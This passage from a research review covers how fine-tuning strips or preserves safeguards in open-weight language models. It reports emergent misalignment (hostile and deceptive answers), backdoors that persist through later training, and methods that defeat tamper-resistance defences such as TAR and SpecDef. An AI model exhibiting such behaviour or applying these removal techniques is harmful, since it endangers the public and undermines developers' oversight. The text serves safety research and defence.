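This error is less likely to affect Cao and colleagues' results because they labelled incoherent text separately. Their two AI judges, from different model families, also agreed on 98.7 per cent of the adapters' answers. Accidental loss is therefore fairly common, but one percentage from one test is weak evidence about any particular derivative.

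Careful training can prevent some of the loss of safeguards. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe answers from 16 per cent to about 5 per cent by choosing better values for ordinary training settings, without making the models less useful. They identified unsafe answers by matching keywords, a crude method, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

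There is less evidence about derivatives published for real use. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven had lower rates of safety violations and seven did not, and the average difference was no larger than chance would produce. A clinic therefore can't tell from the label "medical" whether a model has kept its safeguards. Google's MedGemma, for example, was worse than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and better at 27 billion.

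This is partly encouraging for the many-holders view. Careful holders can restore lost refusals with little effort, but they first have to notice the loss, which means testing each new version and checking by hand that the test measures safety.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways that a refusal test won't catch. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, then asked it unrelated questions. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested that a woman who was fed up with her husband might hire a hitman. The rate was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1.

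Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The affected models still refused most openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing, by contrast, complied with harmful requests but didn't become broadly hostile. The effect also didn't appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

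Attempts to reproduce the effect in open-weight models have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with one random seed but not another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a separate study of open models in which the rate was well under 1 per cent.

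Schreiber and Goldstein think the broad misbehaviour comes largely from training for too long. They saved copies of each model during training, and in five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task without measurable broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues had concluded from runs on a Qwen model that stopping early was not a simple remedy. The disagreement matters to careful holders because stopping early would be an easy precaution if it works.

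In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to put such results on a common scale. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is (r′ − r) / (1 − r), the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

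Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers were responsible. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between score and model size. The two newest models were the least affected. This might be a sign of progress, but the adapters reached fewer parts of Qwen3.8 than of the others, which alone could explain its near-zero score. A low average can also hide a serious fault, as with Gemma-4-31B, which scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception.

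Domingues and colleagues chose datasets already known to cause problems, so their scores don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect. For a clinic with sound medical data, lost refusals are probably a greater risk than this effect.

### Flaws that come with the parent model

A derivative also starts with the faults of the model it came from. *One Leak Away* (2025) compared five models fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 chat model for different purposes. Inputs that exploited weaknesses in one had moderate but consistent success against the others. Someone who studies the public parent can therefore learn something about its private derivatives.

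Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning. A backdoor is a planted, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean parent, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models adapted to work as software engineers, backdoors can remain active through harmless later training and an attacker can deliberately make them more persistent.

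Later fine-tuning may erase a backdoor, leave part or all of it, or reroute it (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026). Training often leaves the hidden behaviour intact, probably because harmless data seldom contain the trigger. Someone who fine-tunes the model can therefore lose useful refusals while keeping a backdoor that nobody knew about. A developer who discovers such a flaw in the original model can't assume that fine-tuning has removed it from the derivatives, or that all of them still have it.

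### Deliberate removal

The average result of ordinary fine-tuning is a poor measure of how well a safeguard resists someone who will keep trying until it fails, so researchers have to search for the worst result they can produce. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *TAMPERBENCH* for 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. They presented the benchmark at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026.

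TamperBench includes nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to represent accidents. Six use fine-tuning to remove safeguards deliberately. The last changes the model's internal activity while it runs, but not its weights. For each of the 21 models and each kind of tampering, a program ran 40 trials to search for the most harmful result, making 7,560 trials in all.

A result counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that began at 45 per cent, for example, had to score at least 40.5 per cent. Without that limit, the search sometimes severely damaged the model's capabilities. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model in that state may agree to a harmful request without being able to give much help.

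Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, an existing test that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. An average of 0.75 could therefore come from full help with three quarters of the requests or from fairly good help with all of them.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One kind of tampering produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models, but several others were nearly as effective, so blocking only that one would have helped little.

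Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. The 0.35 probably overstates the danger from a careful holder such as a clinic, because the search kept the most harmful of its trials and a clinic would have no reason to do that.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models, which had only been pre-trained, with versions their developers had trained further to follow instructions and, in some cases, to refuse. The further training seemed to help somewhat in the Qwen3 family, where Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering and its base model averaged 0.84. But in the Llama 3 family, the instruction-trained versions usually scored higher than their base models, most clearly at the smallest size.

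This seems to be because the score combines a model's willingness to comply with the quality of its answers. After tampering, the base and instruction-trained Llama models refused about equally often, but the instruction-trained ones wrote better answers. The instruction-trained Qwen models refused more often than their base models and gave worse answers when they complied. A developer can't assume that its usual safety training makes a model harder to tamper with, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safeguard was weaker.

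In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no safer. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights. Hossain and colleagues tried a second kind on only one of the larger models, Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.88, almost the same as Qwen3-8B. Two larger models are too few to establish a trend, and the leading open-weight models are larger still.

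The benchmark has other limits. It tests safeguards that depend on refusal, so its results don't apply directly to a model that never learned the dangerous material. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to convincing answers, which can be wrong, so a high score doesn't prove that a tampered model could help someone carry out an attack. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many people have the skill and equipment to repeat its search.

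On this evidence, supporters of hosting are right that refusal training alone won't stop a determined party that has the weights. The preparation view depends on either a different kind of safeguard or a way to make refusal much harder to remove.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

Customers can also weaken a hosted model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found this in *Illusory Safety* (2025) with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the provider still runs the fine-tuned model and can add other safeguards. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have been enough in their tests, although they knew of no method that guarantees safety against more sophisticated attempts.

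A provider can also inspect a customer's fine-tuned model before deploying it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent receives the training data and both the original and fine-tuned models, then rates the fine-tuned model's risk from 0 to 10. The agent must consider whether the model still refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers would be useful in practice, and whether bad behaviour has spread beyond the subject of the training.

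If the audit finds a problem, the provider can reject or repair the model. The probes that Cao and colleagues tested offer another safeguard, because a monitor built for the original model can still recognise harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. The provider could then block those requests even if the customer's version no longer refuses them.

Some defences work during fine-tuning, for example by adding safety examples to the customer's data, and others repair the weights afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that a developer can enforce either kind only if it controls the fine-tuning. Careful users of an open-weight model can still apply these methods to their own copies.

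## Training a model so that its safeguards resist later changes

A developer that wants an open-weight model to resist tampering has to build in the resistance before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. Most of these defences did well in their inventors' tests but performed much worse when others tested them.

At each step of fine-tuning, a program runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes its loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the desired one. The program also computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. A defender can try to make these steps fail when the examples are harmful, or can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

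### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated attacks. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. To suppress knowledge of bioweapons, for example, it trains the model until texts on that subject produce something close to random noise in the inner layers. It then strengthens the safeguard by repeating a cycle:

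1. Pick an attack from a prepared set and fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful data for several steps.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful copy.

Ordinary safety training reduces the harm measured before anyone tampers with a model's weights, while TAR reduces the harm measured after a simulated attack, averaged over a prepared set of attacks. A model with no abilities left would also score well on this measure, so TAR adds a penalty if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, or if its internal activity on that text drifts away from the original model's.

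TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks, reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was feasible. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods each train a model against only a narrow class of attacks. They suggest that training against a wider variety might make the resistance more general.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

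In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) accept that an attacker can fine-tune the model, so they try to make the result worthless. Their method, SEAM, compares the gradient from harmful examples, g<sub>a</sub>, with the gradient from ordinary ones, g<sub>b</sub>. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as low as possible.

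An attacker's step moves the weights by −η g<sub>a</sub>, where η is the learning rate and g<sub>a</sub> is the gradient of the attacker's loss. For a small step, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by about −η times the length of g<sub>a</sub>, times the length of the ordinary loss's gradient, times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is negative, a step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. For example, if both gradients have length 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the cosine is −0.8, the ordinary loss rises by about 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

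SEAM's full loss has two more terms. One makes the model initially worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. The other trains the model to refuse. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks did little harm to the model's general abilities, so that term causes the self-destruction. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a model with billions of weights. Wang and colleagues instead move the weights slightly and measure how the gradients change.

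One test of SEAM used Llama 2 (7 billion weights), with seven categories of harmful request for the defensive training and seven others for the attack. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 77.5 per cent and kept nearly all its general ability. The SEAM model scored zero for harmfulness, but its average on four general tests fell from 50.9 to 26.6 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of them.

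The gentlest attack in that test worked better, raising the SEAM model's harmfulness to 11.7 per cent while leaving its abilities almost intact. That is slightly above the 10 per cent at which Wang and colleagues count a working model as compromised. They leave open whether SEAM would withstand an attack designed to teach one harmful task while preserving general ability, and whether it would work on very large models.

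### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

TAR and SEAM both start with a model that may already have learned dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed such material from the training data and trained new models from scratch. They studied biology that might help someone make a weapon, using published and fairly harmless science as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

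The researchers had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for those terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 per cent of the documents. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training, and those that looked harmless were kept. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model.

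The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested them with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge. They found that someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for blind guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

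O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in about 10,000 steps that took 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

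Filtering training data leaves a large gap, because a model can still use facts that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text.

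It is unclear how much this gap matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. Casper and colleagues reply that experts search their own field better than beginners do, so a model with expert knowledge might find and combine information that a model without it would miss. They know of no direct test of this with large models.

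Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Growing a pathogen requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost any human writing. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data filtered for toxic text didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has also failed for some narrower scientific topics, and that one implementation was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hacking knowledge may be even harder to filter out, since finding a security hole takes much the same knowledge whether someone wants to exploit it or repair it.

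### Reshaping the weights

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), a method that makes further training extremely difficult but leaves a model's answers almost unchanged.

Suppose a model with a single weight multiplies its input by 2, and someone wants to train it to multiply by 3. With an input of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −1 and the weight moves from 2 to 2.1. A model that instead applies two weights in turn, 2,000 and 0.001, gives the same output because their product is still 2. But the gradient for the small weight is now −2,000, so one step at the same learning rate moves it from 0.001 to about 200, and the model then multiplies by about 400,000. A learning rate low enough to prevent this would barely change most of a real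 model's weights.

SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few of the model's weight matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in particular directions. SpecDef also inserts an extra layer that shrinks the result by the same amount. Rosati and colleagues applied it to five layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, in which earlier training had suppressed biological knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning recovered the knowledge in roughly 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. When they multiplied the singular values by 10,000, the model broke down within about ten steps at all five learning rates they tried. Before any fine-tuning, SpecDef changed the model's scores on general tests by about one percentage point at most.

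An attacker who knows about the defence can undo it. In the example, the attacker multiplies 2,000 by 0.001 and puts back the single weight of 2. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also prove a broader limit, which would apply even if a developer disguised the extra layers. If the largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce it to M<sup>1/k</sup> by splitting each of n affected layers into k, which adds at most (k − 1) × n layers. For M = 10,000, k = 4 and five affected layers, the attacker adds 15 layers to reduce the value to 10. If the developer raises M to 100 million, the attacker can still reach 10 with k = 8 and 35 extra layers. The developer has to square M each time to make the attacker double k.

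The proof relies on technical assumptions that common types of model roughly satisfy. Rosati and colleagues conclude that an informed attacker can defeat any defence that works only by slowing training. They still think SpecDef could prevent accidental misuse and make attacks more troublesome, but say stronger security will need a different kind of method.

### What other people's tests found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the published tests of two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions towards noise. Its inventors had reported that their model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

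That test had presented the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack. They did the same with three attacks that TAR had reportedly withstood wholly or in part. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, but the most successful run of each attack broke the defence, raising the model's score on WMDP-Bio from about 25 to more than 60 per cent.

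Much of TAR's success seemed to come from instability at the start of fine-tuning. The first few steps produced very large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. When Qi and colleagues started with smaller steps and increased them more gradually, the attack worked every time. Some of the knowledge was also easy to reach before any fine-tuning. One version of the TAR model scored at chance level on WMDP-Bio in the usual format, but above 45 per cent when the testers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers.

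Training on unrelated material also restored much of the knowledge that TAR had supposedly removed, and RepNoise failed in a similar way after only 100 harmless examples. Harmless examples could not have brought the knowledge back if it had been gone. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on Wikipedia text, the knowledge did not appear, which is some of the best evidence that it is absent from those models rather than suppressed.

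Qi and colleagues also criticised how TAR's inventors had summarised their results. The main result was an average over the 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. But breaking a model takes only one successful attack. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

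Rosati and colleagues retested ten earlier defences at several learning rates, and none withstood ordinary fine-tuning at every rate. The table gives the average number of fine-tuning steps before a model scored above 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio, for two of those rates.

| Model | Score before attack | Steps at rate 0.00001 | Steps at rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 | 48% | 20 | 10 |
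| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Strictly filtered model | 41% | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

At one tenth of the first learning rate in the table, the TAR model was still at 31 per cent after 510 steps. A tester who had tried only that rate would have thought the defence was very strong.

The filtered model lasted longest, but 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because O'Brien and colleagues had removed those that a model could guess from the answer choices. If Rosati and colleagues left them in, some of the rise from 41 to 62 per cent could reflect better guessing rather than better knowledge of biology. The attacks also used different settings. Until someone runs both attacks on the same questions, 10,000 steps is better read as the result of one demanding test than as a guarantee.

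Hossain and colleagues used the TamperBench benchmark to search for the worst result of tampering with models that have defences based on refusal. Of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct they tested, only the one with TAR had a clearly lower worst-case harm score, about 0.76 compared with 0.88 without a defence. But the TAR model was much less capable even before anyone attacked it, scoring about 18 per cent on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

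Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. On the two models for which they report the comparison, four defences left the average harm from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure. Two others reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, and attackers could still make those models harmful. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These runs used the settings from the original papers, which may not have suited every model. When the researchers tuned two of the defences more carefully, a full-strength attack still succeeded.

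Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. A defence's inventors often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best methods have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps in tests by others. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that simpler methods, which need no fine-tuning, can also get harmful answers from models defended with TAR and SEAM.

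### Paying once and sharing the result

A defence that eventually fails may still make tampering more expensive. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence could raise the cost considerably. But an attacker who pays that cost can give the modified model away to others.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of tampering with the undefended model | $20 |
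| Factor by which the defence raises that cost | 1,000 |
| People who want a tampered copy | 5,000 |

Tampering with the defended model costs $20,000. If all 5,000 people had to do it separately, the total cost would be $100 million, and nearly all of them would give up. If one person does it and all 5,000 share the copy and split the cost, each pays $4, which is less than the $20 each would have paid to tamper with the undefended model alone. In general, the defence no longer raises the price per person once the number of people sharing a copy exceeds the factor by which the defence raised the cost, which is 1,000 here.

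A defence that makes tampering more expensive can still work if nobody is willing to pay. Suppose 1,000 parties would tamper with the model if it cost $20, but only ten would if it cost $20,000, and each of those ten has an independent 20 per cent chance of publishing the result. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent. The defence has deterred 99 per cent of the attackers but probably hasn't kept the tampered model off the internet. If it deterred all but one of them, the chance would fall to 20 per cent.

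Most of the expense of attacking a filtered model is probably in the data. O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, while the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their stand-in data. But data are as easy to share as weights. Someone could also reuse the same dataset to attack later filtered models, so it could remain useful after a better model had replaced the tampered copy.

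Careful holders who might weaken a safeguard by accident each fine-tune their own copy and don't want a tampered one. A modest defence is therefore more useful to them than it is against criminals, who can use a tampered copy that someone else has shared. Hossain and colleagues tried a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data, which is closer to a careless choice of dataset than to sabotage. Booster, a defence that trains a model to be less sensitive to harmful changes, reduced the resulting harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. The evidence for the preparation view is stronger for accidental damage than for determined attacks.

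### Honest repairs to a defended model

A safeguard that survives fine-tuning carries over to models derived from the original, so nobody has to find whoever holds them and send a fix. This in effect corrects those models in advance, but the developer has to decide before release which behaviour to protect, and may decide wrongly.

Suppose a developer has used SEAM to protect its model's refusals to discuss opioids, and a pain clinic wants to fine-tune the model to give safe doses. The clinic would train it on detailed answers to questions about opioids, as a drug dealer would. SEAM responds to the gradient, which depends on the training examples, not on why someone chose them. If the clinic's examples are similar enough to the dealer's, the clinic's correction could damage the model. Wang and colleagues found that a model destroyed this way was extremely hard to restore, but the clinic could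 download the original again and lose only its own work.

The available tests of ordinary fine-tuning are more reassuring than this reasoning suggests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned defended and undefended models on four harmless tasks. The model defended with SEAM scored 94.4 per cent at judging the tone of film reviews, compared with 94.0 per cent for the undefended model, and 17.3 per cent on school maths, compared with 18.8 per cent. However, none of the four tasks was close to a forbidden subject.

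Another test used 2,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, to fine-tune both the SEAM model and the undefended one. The SEAM model's rate of mistaken refusals fell from 16 to 8 per cent, and its general ability was unharmed. It still refused 98 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 90 per cent for the undefended model. This suggests that an honest holder can correct some excessive refusals without setting off the self-destruction, at least when the new examples are clearly harmless. The clinic's opioid questions would be a harder case.

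The evidence on TAR is less encouraging. Qi and colleagues found that a later version of the TAR model had become too sensitive to harmless biology questions, which a biology teacher would want to fix. But when they fine-tuned the model on texts covering knowledge that TAR was meant to preserve, it regained most of its score on the weapons questions. A teacher who tried a similar fix could remove the safeguard without noticing.

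Data filtering interferes least with legitimate repairs. Its mistakes mostly consist of removing harmless material, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much so that they would miss less. If a hospital laboratory finds that its model lacks some ordinary microbiology, it can put a textbook chapter in the prompt or fine-tune the model on its own material. An attacker can restore dangerous knowledge in the same way, but needs more specialised texts. If the developer learns after release that the filter missed something, the repair is harder, because it would have to filter the data again, train a new model and persuade people to switch.

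SpecDef would obstruct honest holders most, because it slows training on every kind of data. The developer could keep an ordinary copy and release new versions based on it, but holders could not easily fine-tune the published model to fix a fault themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the many-holders view. Rosati and colleagues also found that simple quantisation, which they had tried as a possible attack, immediately made the model unstable. A clinic that compressed such a model this way to fit on a laptop would probably find it no longer worked.

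## How derivatives spread on Hugging Face and how many can be traced

A developer looking for derivatives of its model will search mainly on Hugging Face, where anyone who publishes a model can name the one it came from. Most of what researchers know about how derivatives spread comes from these entries, which are optional and unchecked.

### Family trees built from declared parents

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) downloaded the records of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. When a model's record listed a base model, they linked the two as child and parent, and they joined these links into family trees. A model with no declared parent starts its own tree. For example, two sizes of Qwen 1.5 count as unrelated because each is available as a separate base model.

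Their tree for Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, contains the original and 146 derivatives across five generations. Eighteen derivatives, five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies, were made directly from IBM's files. The other 128 all descend from two of those five fine-tunes, one of which has many more offspring than the other.

If IBM found a fault in Granite and told only the publishers of its 18 direct children, it would reach 12 per cent of the derivatives. It would do better to start with the publishers of the two fine-tunes that others have built on, since all the remaining derivatives descend from those two. But if the publisher of the one with more descendants had left the parent field empty, that fine-tune and its descendants would be missing from the tree, and IBM would have to identify them some other way.

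Most model families are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 declared fine-tuning links. In 40,922 cases the parent was also a declared fine-tune, and in 10,965 the grandparent was too. So about 79 per cent of these fine-tunes are one step from a base model, and 6 per cent are at least three steps away. A few families are nearly 40 generations deep.

In a long chain of derivatives, one missing entry makes every model below it untraceable to the original. Suppose nine publishers in ten name the parent. A direct child then has a 90 per cent chance of being traceable to the original, but a model four steps down has only a 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66 per cent, chance. The true rate is unknown. Publishers declared only about one model in ten on the site to be a fine-tune, and the rest are a mixture of originals, adapters, compressed copies, merges and undeclared fine-tunes.

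### What derivatives lose on the way down

About a third of the models, some 610,000, had no model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model and its risks. Most of these models had no declared relatives, so the missing cards affect the family trees less than one might expect. Models with declared relatives almost always had a card, though some cards were only a few characters long. A developer searching for derivatives among models with neither a card nor declared relatives has little to go on except the files.

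On average, a parent's card was also about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivatives had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that a program wrote at least part of it. Someone who finds a grandchild model with such a card may never see a warning on the original's card, and may not know which model is the original.

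Some derivatives also carry a different licence from their parent model. Laufer and colleagues found this in 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent-child links they compared, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and forbids some uses, such as sexual chatbots. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has those conditions.

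Some of these changes may break the parent model's licence terms. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Even if the original terms still apply, a holder two generations down who reads "Apache 2.0" has no reason to think that Google set any conditions. If a developer's licence required holders to install safety updates, later holders might likewise not learn of that duty from the licence they see.

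The declared purpose of a model also changed on 23 per cent of links, for example from generating text to classifying it. A developer that traces such a derivative still has to check whether the fault matters in it. A fault that makes a model recommend wrong doses, for instance, can't have that effect in a model that only classifies film reviews.

### Which models and publishers dominate

Alibaba's Qwen has become the most common parent model. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or over 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, ahead of Google's 82,506 and about 2.6 times Meta's total. That same month, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网,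 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hugging Face | More than 113,000 |
| March | Hugging Face, every model with a Qwen tag | More than 200,000 |
| August | Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| August | Alibaba | More than 300,000 |
| November | Hugging Face | More than 170,000 |

Hugging Face's three narrower counts are reasonably consistent, since people were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba's figure is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month. It may include models on other sites, or models that use the Qwen name without declaring a parent. To notify everyone who had published a derivative, Alibaba would first have to choose between these lists, which differ by well over 100,000 models.

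Many derivatives come from people and groups who specialise in repackaging other developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, LM Studio Community, which republishes models in compressed form, had 16.4 per cent of all downloads, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek and 4.6 per cent for Qwen. Unsloth, which publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report.

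Large companies do this work as well. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on the August report. Some were fine-tunes, and others were compressed or converted to run on particular chips. NVIDIA and AMD each published more than 200 new models of all kinds in those seven months.

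Repackagers add a step between the developer and the user, because users download the compressed copy from the repackager's page instead of Alibaba's. They could also make correction easier. If a developer persuades one busy account to replace its files, everyone who downloads from that account afterwards gets the repaired version.

### How far correcting the popular models would go

Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated in a very small share of models. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many appeared in more than one week, so the combined list had only 2,875 models, about 0.15 per cent of those on the site, and these accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face's March report gives 49.6 per cent as the share for the top 200 models alone, which is probably a mistake. 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports that by August 2026, 1.5 per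 cent of the site's 2.96 million models had 99.2 per cent of the downloads, and 85.6 per cent of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record where each of 2,875 models came from, along with its size, languages and other details, because Hugging Face's own records often lacked this information. People could not do this for the whole site, which grew by about 2,500 models a day in the first seven months of 2026. But the harm from accidental faults rises roughly with use, so tracing the popular models by hand and correcting them would prevent much of it.

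Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day for each model, and still found that old models had far more downloads than their real use could explain. Some automatic software tests repeatedly download the same small model, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else. Downloads can also understate use, since a company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

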